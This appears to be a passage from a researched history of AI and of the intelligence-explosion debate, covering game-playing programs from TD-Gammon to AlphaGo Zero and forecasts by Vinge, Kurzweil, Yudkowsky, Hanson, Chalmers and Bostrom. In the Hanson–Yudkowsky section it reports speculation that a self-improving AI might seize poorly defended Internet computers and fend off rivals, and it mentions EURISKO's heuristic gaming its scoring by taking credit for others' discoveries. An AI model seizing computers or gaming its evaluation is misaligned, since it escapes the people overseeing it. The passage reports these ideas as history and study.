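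A version that received only the positions of the pieces eventually matched Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games and won the 1989 Computer Olympiad. Tesauro says this took 200,000 games, while *Applications and Case Studies*, a chapter from a textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, gives 300,000. Tesauro then added Neurogammon's hand-designed features, and the later versions played leading human experts.

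| Version | Training games | Result against experts | Points per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 300,000 | −13 points in 51 games | −0.25 |
| 2.0 | 800,000 | −7 points in 38 games | −0.18 |
| 2.1 | 1,500,000 | −1 point in 40 games | −0.03 |
| 3.0 | 1,500,000 | +6 points in 20 games | +0.30 |

The matches were short for a game with dice, and versions 2.0 and later also looked further ahead during play, so the table can't show how much each extra game of training improved play. Detailed analysis of individual moves is better evidence that TD-Gammon had reached the level of the best players. Experts also changed how they played certain opening rolls after studying its choices.

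### Deep Blue

Another IBM team built Deep Blue to play chess mainly by search, looking ahead much as Samuel's checkers program had. Design slides from the Hot Chips engineering conference describe 30 linked computers, each with 16 special chess chips, which together examined an average of 200 million positions a second. The designers took features for judging positions from chess books and added others to correct known weaknesses of computer players. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Hsu (1999) writes that the team changed the weights of these features between games of the 1997 match.

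In May 1997 Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. According to Peterson (1997), in *Silicon Champions of the Game*, no computer had won a match against a reigning champion before. Simon and Newell had expected a computer champion by 1968.

*So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov*, an article in the magazine *BYTE*, attributes the result largely to its builders' pursuit of speed. Deep Blue was about 4,000 times as fast as an early predecessor, which examined 50,000 positions a second. A typical chess position offers 30 to 40 moves, but a program can skip lines of play that a sensible opponent would never allow, so at best each further move multiplies the work by about six. Even then, a 4,000-fold increase in speed lets the machine search only four or five moves further, counting both players' moves.

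### What people made of the two programs

The chess match made headlines around the world, and some commentators wrote as if computers had begun to take over. A year before the match, the AI researcher Drew McDermott had told his students that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), he admits his mistake and describes many people insisting that the machine was not intelligent and that its victory had no bearing on AI's future.

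In a draft written before Deep Blue's victory, John McCarthy (1989) complained that chess programming resembled a sport and a business more than a science. He noted that the chess machine Deep Thought had beaten a grandmaster with millions of times as much computation as the grandmaster used. The Soviet computer scientist Alexander Kronrod had called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists use to study heredity. In a passage quoted in HiLobrow's *Chess Match* (2010), McCarthy compares chess research to geneticists organising fruit fly races and breeding flies to win them. In Science's *AI as Sport* (1997), he called Deep Blue's win the culmination of a 22-year engineering effort and also "a major sporting event".

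TD-Gammon got much less public attention, but specialists found it more suggestive. Kit Woolsey, one of the world's best backgammon players, told Tesauro that chess computers were "dumb" machines that calculated quickly, while TD-Gammon was a "smart machine" that learned from experience much as people do. He thought it judged unclear positions far better than he did.

Tesauro hoped the method would help with robot control and financial trading, but he pointed out several ways backgammon had made learning easier. The dice forced the program into varied positions, whereas self-play in a game without chance could stay within a narrow range. Even a simple weighted sum of the pieces' positions gave a useful first strategy, which he doubted would be true of chess or Go. A computer could also simulate backgammon perfectly to generate as many games as it needed, while a trading program had only a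 limited market history to learn from. Woolsey's praise is good evidence that the program played backgammon well, but the advantages Tesauro listed are reasons to doubt that the same method would soon work elsewhere.

### Why few researchers spoke of an explosion

Machine learning automated part of the work of building AI, because training procedures set weights for tasks where knowledge engineers would once have written rules. But a better speech recogniser did not help anyone design the next one, and TD-Gammon could not have improved its own learning rule by playing more backgammon. People still chose the models, collected the data and designed most of the features, so the research effort in the feedback model remained almost entirely human.

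Researchers had also narrowed their aims. The roboticist Rodney Brooks complained in 1991 that nobody talked about reproducing the full range of human intelligence any more, and that the field had retreated into "specialized subproblems". Competitions encouraged this, since a team could win by lowering its error rate on one task without making its program more general.

The failures of the 1980s had made "artificial intelligence" an awkward label. IBM did not class Jelinek's speech group as AI, although DARPA's earlier speech programme had been called AI. Neural-network specialists preferred the term "machine learning" and held their own conference from 1987. When the organiser of Europe's main AI conference invited machine-learning researchers to join its programme committee in 2011, few were interested. Scientists who avoided calling their work AI were unlikely to present it as a step towards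 an ultraintelligent machine.

In the early 1990s the ecologist Tom Ray built Tierra, a closer parallel to von Neumann's self-copying machines. Small programs in Tierra copied themselves, mutated, and competed for memory and processor time. Ray reported that they evolved much as living populations do, only faster. But they adapted to survive inside Tierra, not to design better programs. Most people who predicted runaway progress in these years, such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, based their forecasts on the falling price of computing.

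## Singularity forecasts and the debate over self-improving AI, 1983–2014

While most AI researchers kept to narrow problems, a science-fiction writer, an inventor, an economist and several philosophers took up Good's argument. The AI theorist Hutter wrote in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) that the idea took decades to spread from science fiction to popular science magazines and then to serious philosophers. Its supporters and critics disagreed about what had held AI back, which led them to different forecasts. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil blamed slow computers, Eliezer Yudkowsky thought that researchers did not understand intelligence well enough, and Robin Hanson thought that programs contained too little knowledge.

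### Vinge's singularity

Vernor Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. In the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. He wrote that history would then reach a kind of singularity, like the centre of a black hole, and that nobody could foresee what lay beyond it.

Ten years later, Vinge (1993) added a date in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, writing that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought computers might achieve it by themselves, or a large network might "wake up" together with its users. People might also become superhuman through close links with computers or biological improvements to the brain. He thought enhancing people with computers was probably easier than building an AI, because human intelligence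 already exists.

Vinge agreed with Good that minds smarter than humans would create still smarter ones, and he gave a reason to expect this to happen quickly. Natural selection works only as fast as animals live and die. People can imagine the result of a change before trying it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Vinge expected that machines running these simulations much faster would leave people as far behind as people have left animals.

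His date rested largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He admitted that developing the software would probably involve many false starts, so intelligent machines would arrive only after hardware had become much more powerful than the brain. Such a delay could make the change more abrupt, because the first program to work would have more computing power than it needed.

Vinge also described how his forecast might fail. If engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips, hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s and the runaway would never begin. Participants at a 1992 workshop disagreed about how far computers had to go. Some thought the largest machines were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's computing power, while others suspected a gap of up to a factor of ten billion.

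### From a doubling time to a date

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated the computing speed needed to match the brain. The estimate starts with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, which detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Moravec expected cheap computers to reach that speed in the 2020s.

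Moravec found some support for his estimate in chess. Deep Blue's special chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured how much of his brainpower Kasparov used, so the comparison with Deep Blue adds little support for the estimate.

Commenting alongside Hanson (1998) in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg instead counted signals between groups of neurons in the cortex and arrived at a figure a hundred times higher. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that his own estimate rose from 10¹² operations per second in the 1970s to 10¹³ in the 1980s and 10¹⁴ in the 1990s.

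Kurzweil, an inventor who had worked on machines that read text and recognise speech, estimated that copying what each region of the brain does would take 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He estimated that simulating every neuron and connection in detail would take about 10¹⁹. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, has a formula for the computing power that $1,000 buys. For 2005, the result is about 50 billion calculations per second.

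Getting from there to 10¹⁶ requires a 200,000-fold improvement, or about 17.6 doublings. At one doubling a year, a $1,000 computer matches the brain around 2023, the date Kurzweil gives. The table shows how the date changes under other assumptions.

| Calculations per second to match a brain | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ (Moravec) | 2016 | 2021 | 2027 |
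| 10¹⁶ (Kurzweil, function only) | 2023 | 2031 | 2040 |
| 10¹⁹ (Kurzweil, detailed simulation) | 2033 | 2046 | 2060 |

If computing power doubles annually, a thousandfold error in estimating the brain's computing power moves the forecast date by only ten years. A small error in the doubling time can matter more. Kurzweil supports a short doubling time in Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine*, where he reports that computer speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, then every two years, and every year by the time he was writing.

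He explained this trend with a feedback loop. Computing power is proportional to W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and knowledge grows in proportion to computing power:

dW/dt = c · W

By itself this equation gives a constant doubling time, as the feedback model does at r = 1. The doublings come closer together only because Kurzweil also assumed that spending on computing grows exponentially. He considered equations such as dW/dt = W², whose solutions reach infinity at a finite date, but he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy. His Singularity, which he expected around 2045, is therefore not a singularity in the mathematical sense. In his account the loop also did not need AI, because it had been running since the early twentieth century with human engineers doing the research.

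### The missing program

Predicting when hardware will be fast enough for AI does not establish when the software will be ready. John McCarthy, who had been Moravec's adviser, thought the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough, and joked that the field needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

Moravec answered with a history of AI that used computing power to explain both the long disappointment and the recovery. Computers became vastly cheaper between 1960 and 1990, but researchers used the savings to buy smaller machines for more people, so the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS. After 1990 it doubled annually, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country. More power also favoured learning. The best programs on a 1-MIPS machine were carefully written by hand, but at 100 MIPS they had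 so many adjustable numbers that a learning procedure could set them better than a programmer could.

Hanson objected that Moravec had picked his examples from fields such as chess and speech, which many AI researchers had avoided because they knew computing power was the limit there. Those researchers had chosen problems that seemed to depend on knowledge, and faster machines might not help with them. Hanson also asked whether, if computing power was all that mattered, a funder should dismiss most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest.

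In Moravec's example, a thousand researchers each have a 100-MIPS computer, the price of computing halves every year, and human-level AI becomes possible in year 20. If the funder keeps only ten researchers and gives each a computer a hundred times as expensive, the hardware is ready in year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then. Hanson pointed out that the model still did not include how many trials were necessary or what each one cost. He added that if huge teams worked as efficiently as small ones, the best plan would be to stop all research and hire millions of people once the hardware was cheap. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases, but he still thought computing power determined how fast AI advanced.

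On software, Kurzweil replied in Edge's *One Half an Argument* that the program for a brain can't be very long. He estimated that the human genome contains only 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word, while a description of the brain's connections would be a million times longer. He concluded that the genome must specify processes by which the brain organises itself. Kurzweil expected engineers to learn these processes by studying the brain and to use them in self-organising methods such as neural networks.

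The argument shows that an intelligent machine need not start with millions of hand-written rules, but the short program may still be hard to find. Moravec estimated that evolution needed at most about 10¹⁸ "survival experiments" to produce natural intelligence, which is still a great many. The genome also depends on a living cell to carry out its instructions.

### Seed AI

Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, also argued from hardware at first. In a 1996 passage that Hutter quotes, he starts from computing speeds that double every two years. Once machines do the research, each doubling still takes two years of their own time, but they work twice as fast after each one. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the second one year, the third six months, and the whole infinite series four years. Like Solomonoff's equations, the argument assumes that no doubling takes more work than the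 last.

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and turned his attention to software. He proposed building a seed AI, a program that starts below human level but can understand and rewrite its own code. At first its programmers would make most of the improvements. As the program came to understand its design better, it would find more of them itself, until it contributed more than the programmers did. It could be good at programming while still poor at conversation, so it would not need to pass for a person first.

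Yudkowsky thought that neither neural networks nor Cyc, Lenat's project to write down common sense, would lead to such a program. His 2007 essay *Artificial Addition* imagines a world in which calculators exist but nobody understands arithmetic. Some engineers enter facts one by one, such as "seven plus six is thirteen". Others train networks on examples and hope that addition will emerge, or wait for hardware as powerful as the brain. All of them are trying to get around their ignorance of arithmetic. An engineer who understood addition could write a short program to add any two numbers.

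Yudkowsky thought neural networks let their builders hope to create intelligence without understanding it. A seed AI would also find little in their trained weights that it could read and deliberately revise. But the parable depends on intelligence having a compact principle behind it, as addition does. If intelligence is mostly a large collection of useful facts and skills, then gathering them by hand or by training is necessary work.

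### The Gödel machine

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher in Switzerland, published a precise design for a self-rewriting program called the Gödel machine. It has a goal stated as a formula, a procedure that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its code and what is known about its surroundings. It may change any part of its code, including the proof searcher, but only after proving that the change will help.

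Suppose the machine has 1,000 hours left to do as much of a task as possible. It could make a change that takes ten hours to install and makes its work 5 percent faster. The remaining 990 hours would then be worth almost 1,040 at the old speed, so the change is better than doing nothing. The machine must also prove that making this change now is better than continuing to look for another one. Schmidhuber argued that this requirement keeps it from accepting a small gain that would block a larger one.

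EURISKO tried out changes and kept those with high scores, which allowed one heuristic to score well by taking credit for other heuristics' discoveries. A Gödel machine avoids that failure if its axioms are true, but it can't adopt a useful change unless it can prove the change useful. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, and even where a proof exists, the search for it may take impossibly long. Most improvements in AI have come from experiments, without anything close to a proof. The design guarantees that each rewrite is worthwhile but sets no limit on the time between rewrites.

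### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson debated on their shared blog whether an AI could improve itself very quickly, or "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints the posts.

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, whose tools all help to improve one another. It keeps the improvements to itself until it can take over most of the world's industries. He asked what would persuade an investor to believe in such a plan. The closest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart's 1962 proposal to use computers to make better tools for making tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Its tools had not made it dramatically better even at improving tools.

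Yudkowsky replied that the important factor was "recursivity", the speed at which a project's output becomes an input to its next round of work. Engelbart's tools helped people type and find documents, but they didn't change the brains that did most of the inventing. An AI that rewrote its own methods of thinking would improve the part that does the inventing.

#### One project or the whole economy

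Both men thought growth could become much faster. Hanson based his view on economic history. According to figures Hutter quotes, the economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. After another jump of similar size, it would double every month or even every week. Hanson thought software copies of human brains were the most likely cause.

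Hanson expected this growth to spread through the economy, because competitors copy good ideas and depend on one another for supplies. The first farmers and the first industrialists did not shut everyone else out. Yudkowsky thought a single project could pull ahead, since an AI might improve itself faster than outsiders could copy it. It might also take over poorly defended computers on the Internet and defend them against rival AIs.

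#### Few insights or many

Hanson concluded from Engelbart's example that most tools need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users, as well as a few key ones. If the same is true of AI, a small team can't find enough of them alone.

Yudkowsky's main counterexample was the human brain. A few million years of evolution separate it from a chimpanzee's, too little time for natural selection to have made very many distinct improvements, yet only people have built cities. He concluded that a few changes to a mind's basic design, or architecture, can have enormous effects. Hanson thought that people's advantage came largely from culture, which lets each generation add to what earlier ones learned. Both explanations fit the facts, since the change in the brain may have mattered mainly because it made culture possible.

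Yudkowsky also argued that steady, moderate growth was unlikely. He wrote that once a system's improvements feed into its ability to improve, the process should either fizzle out or explode, and that only an exact balance would lead to a gradual takeoff. The feedback model doesn't support such a sharp contrast. With β = 1, each doubling takes about 7 percent longer than the one before if r = 0.9, and about 7 percent less time if r = 1.1, so growth looks fairly steady for several doublings in either case.

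#### Algorithms or computing power

Someone who expects a few insights to be enough will expect better algorithms to matter more than bigger computers. Yudkowsky thought that existing AI programs used hardware very inefficiently and that a good design could run on a modest machine. Hanson's brain copies would need enormous computing power but no theory of intelligence.

In 2013 Katja Grace, working with Yudkowsky's institute, compared the contributions of algorithms and hardware to progress in six fields, including chess, Go and factoring large numbers. She found that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100 percent as much as better hardware. People had found nearly all of these algorithms, often by experimenting on faster computers, so the effects of algorithms and hardware are hard to separate.

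#### Two lessons from Lenat

Both sides of the debate cited Lenat's EURISKO and Cyc. Yudkowsky wrote that EURISKO, from the 1980s, might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built, and that Lenat had wasted his life on Cyc afterwards. He thought EURISKO had stalled because it lacked the abstract understanding that lets people skip most of the possibilities in a search. It could rewrite its heuristics but had no good way to decide which rewrites were promising.

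Hanson answered in a post called "I Heart Cyc". He thought Lenat was right to conclude from EURISKO's failure that a program has to know a great deal before it can learn for itself. He considered architecture overrated and complained that researchers liked to start again with a new design when they should have been adding to a shared store of content.

EURISKO lacked both a deep understanding of its own methods and a large store of knowledge, so its example can't show which of these explanations is right. Lenat had hoped that Cyc's knowledge would let it learn most things by reading, but it could not yet do so.

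The two men met again in June 2011 for a debate at the trading firm Jane Street. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first movers in the farming and industrial revolutions did of theirs. Hanson reported that the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards.

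### Chalmers's argument and Hutter's question

The philosopher David Chalmers gave Good's argument its most careful form in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He used "AI" for a machine of human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far above the cleverest person as that person is above a mouse. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

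1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line holds only "absent defeaters", meaning if nothing such as a war, a disaster or a decision to stop prevents it. Chalmers allowed centuries for "before long" and decades for "soon after", so his argument doesn't require the fast takeoff that Yudkowsky expected.

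Chalmers supported the first premise by pointing out that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, and that a machine could in principle imitate the brain. The second premise depends on how people make the first AI. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't adjust the method to get a child far cleverer than any before. He thought programming and machine learning were different because researchers can extend them with better algorithms, more data or faster computers.

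Chalmers's third premise needs an assumption that Good had left out, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers called this the proportionality thesis. If every generation of machines is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, the 25th successor is more than ten times as intelligent as the first machine. Chalmers recognised diminishing returns as a possible obstacle but thought the most serious obstacles were motivational, such as people or machines choosing not to build more intelligent successors.

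Hutter accepted most of this analysis and agreed that disinclination was the most likely obstacle, though not a very likely one. He doubted that anyone had said clearly what would explode. More computing power gives a speed explosion, which is not necessarily an intelligence explosion. If engineers speed up every mind in a simulated society together with its surroundings, the inhabitants notice no difference, but outsiders see the society change faster and faster until they can't follow it. Hutter added that an advanced society would compress its information to save space. Perfectly compressed information looks like random noise, so outsiders might not be able to tell that intelligence was involved.

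His question also matters for more ordinary cases. A thousand copies of a mediocre researcher, or one copy running a thousand times faster, would do more work without necessarily having better ideas. In the feedback model, all of this work counts as research effort.

### The complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed Kurzweil's date in the magazine *Technology Review*. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, an outline of their article, they saw three ways to get the necessary software: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating it without understanding it, or creating something equivalent from scratch. They did not expect any of these to succeed by 2045.

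Their main reason was a "complexity brake". The further scientists get in explaining a natural system such as the brain, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. Allen and Greaves therefore expected the study of intelligence to slow as it advanced, however fast computers became. This corresponds to a large β in the feedback model. They thought AI research showed the same pattern, since its programs remained narrow and brittle after decades of work.

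In *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), Kurzweil complained that Allen had not addressed his book, which he had written to answer objections such as the claim that software was "stuck in the mud". He cited a standard production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors sped up the solution by a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms by a factor of about 43,000.

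The example shows that software can improve faster than hardware. But production planning has an exact mathematical definition, and human mathematicians made the improvements. Allen and Greaves were writing about a problem that nobody could yet define, so the brake they described might still apply to it, though they had no measurement of its strength.

### Bostrom and the record of past booms

In 2009 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion, and Markoff (2016) reported in *The New York Times* that most AI researchers still discounted the idea. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, brought it to a much wider audience in 2014 with his book *Superintelligence*.

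Bostrom opened with failed predictions about AI. He observed that the expected date of human-level AI had kept receding, and that forecasters liked to place it about twenty years ahead, near enough to attract attention but far enough away to be a safe prediction. In each boom, programs that did well in demonstrations failed on larger problems or outside their narrow fields. Bostrom concluded that the problem was harder than the pioneers had thought, but that their failures didn't show how much harder it was or that it would never be solved. He also noted that most of the pioneers who expected human-level machines had hardly considered that such machines might soon surpass people, or that this could be dangerous.

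Nick Bostrom and Vincent Müller surveyed about 170 people, including members of AI conferences and some of the field's most cited authors. The median respondent gave a 50 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040, and gave superintelligence a 10 percent chance of following within two years and a 75 percent chance within thirty. The most cited authors were more cautious, at 5 and 50 percent. Few respondents therefore expected a fast takeoff. People interested in the subject were probably more likely to answer.

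Bostrom himself thought that a takeoff, if it happened, would probably be explosive. He wrote the speed of improvement as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that people and the AI put into improving the AI, weighted by skill. Recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. If the AI supplies most of the effort and recalcitrance stays constant, its intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls as the AI improves, growth is faster than exponential.

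He argued that recalcitrance might be low near human level, and he gave a reason for each of the rival explanations of AI's slow progress. If software had been the obstacle, computers would be far more powerful than necessary by the time someone wrote a good program, and engineers could run it faster or in many copies at once. If programs had known too little, one that learned to read could absorb the contents of the Internet. And if a single insight had been missing, finding it might take a program from well below human level to well above it.

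All three would give the AI a large boost, but only once each. A program can read the existing library only once, and after it has taken up the spare hardware it has to wait for more. To keep the explosion going, it would have to make new discoveries. People had made almost all of the discoveries in AI's past booms, so those booms could not show how quickly an AI would make its own.

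## Deep learning and self-play, 2012–2019

Hanson and Yudkowsky had disagreed about whether AI needed more knowledge or better architecture. From 2012, the largest gains came from training bigger neural networks on more data with faster chips, a method both had regarded as unpromising or secondary.

### AlexNet

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs that people labelled over the Internet. In its yearly contest, programs learned from about 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories, such as "leopard" and "container ship", and then named the object in new pictures. A program made an error if the right label was not among its five best guesses. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a network now known as AlexNet. Its error rate was 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up, which relied on measurements that people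 had designed.

AlexNet had eight layers with about 60 million adjustable weights in all. The first five layers were convolutional, meaning that each unit receives only a small patch of the image and the layer applies the same weights to every patch. An edge detector therefore works anywhere in the picture, whereas the simple digit reader described at the start failed if a digit was a little to the left. The last three layers combined the results into a score for each category.

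The units in these layers output their weighted sum if it was positive and 0 otherwise. The slope of that function is 1 for any positive sum, so unlike the older curve, it did not shrink the error signal passing back through active units. Training took five or six days on two graphics processors, which were made for video games and do many simple calculations at once.

Most of the techniques were old. Researchers had used backpropagation since the 1980s, Bell Labs had trained convolutional networks to read digits, and other groups had already trained networks on graphics processors. One recent addition was dropout, which randomly switches off units during training so that the network can't rely on memorising particular pictures. The labelled data and computing power had changed far more than the method, as Moravec's account of AI would suggest. People still chose the layers, and thousands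 of people had labelled the pictures.

### One algorithm for many Atari games

The London company DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, applied deep networks to Atari video games. Its program received the pixels on the screen and the score. For each joystick action, the network estimated how many points would follow, and training moved that estimate toward the points just won plus the highest estimate for the next screen. TD-Gammon had learned backgammon in a similar way.

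The first version of DeepMind's Atari program, in 2013, played seven games. By 2015 a single algorithm, with the same settings for every game, had learned 49, and in 29 of them it reached at least 75 percent of a professional tester's score. DeepMind trained a new network for each game, so the learning method was more general than any network it produced. The program scored nothing in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player has to make a long series of correct moves before winning any points.

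### AlphaGo

Go was harder. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind, 2016) puts the number of legal moves at about 250 per position, against 35 in chess. Nobody had found a good formula for judging a position. The best programs, which had reached the level of strong amateurs, used Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a position by playing many quick games from it to the end and averaging the results.

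DeepMind's program, AlphaGo, added neural networks that it trained in three stages:

1. A "policy network" learned to predict human moves from 30 million positions played on a Go server. It was right 57 percent of the time, while the best earlier program managed 44.4 percent.
2. A copy of this network played against its own earlier versions. Training made the moves of the winner more likely and those of the loser less likely. The copy then beat the original in more than 80 percent of games.
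3. A "value network" learned to predict the winner from a position. Trained on whole human games, it memorised the results, because neighbouring positions differ by one stone but share one outcome. The team therefore generated 30 million new positions, each from a separate game of self-play.

During a game, the policy network suggested moves for the search to examine. Each position's score was the average of the value network's estimate and the result of a quick playout. The network that imitated people worked better for suggesting moves than its stronger copy. Silver and colleagues supposed this was because people consider a more varied set of good moves.

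AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. In October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none, a result that experts had thought at least a decade away. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one.

### AlphaGo Zero

In *AlphaGo Zero*, published in October 2017, Silver and Hassabis announced a version of AlphaGo that used no human games. For any position, its single network gave a probability p for each move and an estimate v of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The weights started at random. Training then repeated the following loop.

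**Search.** From the current position, the program works down a tree of possible moves. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), at each step it takes the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + N)

Q is the average estimated value of the positions the search has reached so far after the move, P is the probability the network gave the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and c is a constant. The second term favours moves that the network rated as probable but the search has rarely tried. When the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search uses the result to update Q for each move that led there.

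Suppose c = 1 and the search has made 100 visits. Move A has P = 0.6, Q = 0.50 and 80 visits, which gives 0.50 + 0.6 × 10/81 = 0.57. Move B has P = 0.1, Q = 0.45 and 4 visits, which gives 0.45 + 0.1 × 10/5 = 0.65. The search tries B next. If B turns out well, its average rises and the search visits it more.

**Play.** After 1,600 such simulations, the program chooses a move according to each move's share of the visits. Suppose B received 75 percent of the visits, A 15 percent, and the other moves together 10 percent. The program records these shares as π and plays on to the end of the game. The rules of Go determine the winner, and the result, z, is 1 or −1.

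**Train.** The program adjusts the weights to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

along with a small penalty for large weights. The first term is the error in predicting the winner. If v was 0.2 and the player won, it is 0.64. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's. In the example, the network gave B only 10 percent, so training raises that toward 75 percent. Next time the network suggests B at once, and the search can spend its effort on what follows.

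If the new network won at least 55 percent of its games against the best one so far, it replaced that network in self-play. Samuel's Beta had adopted Alpha's formula in much the same way.

The self-play loop improves the network because searching 1,600 positions produces better moves than evaluating only the current one. The network's estimates can't drift away from actual results because the rules determine the winner of every game.

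### Scores and computing power

The first run took about three days and 4.9 million games, with about 0.4 seconds per move, according to lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024). After 36 hours, the program surpassed the version that had beaten Lee, according to Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete*. After three days, it beat that version by 100 games to none. A 40-day run produced an even stronger player. The ratings below come from *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), in which a 200-point gap means the higher-rated player has a 75 percent chance of winning. TPUs are Google's own chips for neural networks.

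| Version | Learned from human games | Chips for neural networks in play | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Yes | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Yes | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days (2017) | No | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

Scientific American reported that AlphaGo Zero's training involved four TPUs, but the four TPUs in the last row are the hardware the finished program used to play. If a game lasts 200 moves, 4.9 million games at 0.4 seconds a move would take more than 12 years to play one after another, so about 1,500 had to be in progress at any moment to fit them into three days. DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate games for AlphaZero, the next version.

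The program's Elo rating rose quickly at first and then more slowly. It reached 3,739 in a day and a half, and after 40 days of training it was about 1,450 points higher. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the later points still represent a very large improvement.

### The part that search played

These programs needed tree search, a technique from the symbolic era for looking ahead through possible moves. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) rates KataGo, a later program of the same type, at about 2,738 without search, the level of a weak professional. With a search of 512 simulations a move, KataGo reached about 4,500, more than 600 points above the best human player.

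Each doubling of the search between 8 and 512 simulations added roughly 240 rating points. Equal gains in strength therefore required twice as much search each time, as they had for earlier chess programs. Neural networks made the search far more selective but did not remove this limit. Opponents trained in the same work beat KataGo by steering it into positions it misjudged, so millions of games of self-play had left weaknesses that nobody had noticed.

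### AlphaZero and KataGo

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, December 2017) applied one algorithm, AlphaZero, to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). AlphaZero passed the leading chess program, Stockfish, after four hours of training and won 28 games against it, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. As with the Atari games, DeepMind trained a separate network for each game.

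Others soon caught up. Facebook trained its own version, ELF OpenGo, on 2,000 graphics processors for about two weeks. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, which surpassed ELF OpenGo after 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors, using about a fiftieth of the computation.

One of Wu's improvements addressed a conflict in the training data. Learning to predict winners requires many games, since each supplies only one result, but learning to choose moves requires a deep search at every turn, which slows down play. KataGo searched deeply on a quarter of its turns and quickly on the rest, and it recorded only the deep searches. Wu also trained the network to predict who would own each point of the board at the end of the game. If it lost because it misjudged one corner, training could then correct its evaluation of that corner, whereas the result alone would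 not have identified the mistake. Unlike the first change, this one used knowledge of Go.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

During AlphaGo's match with Lee, Yudkowsky (2016) suggested in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* that a game against a superhuman machine might look evenly matched to human observers until the machine won. He then added a note that AlphaGo's loss in the fourth game had at least partly invalidated the post.

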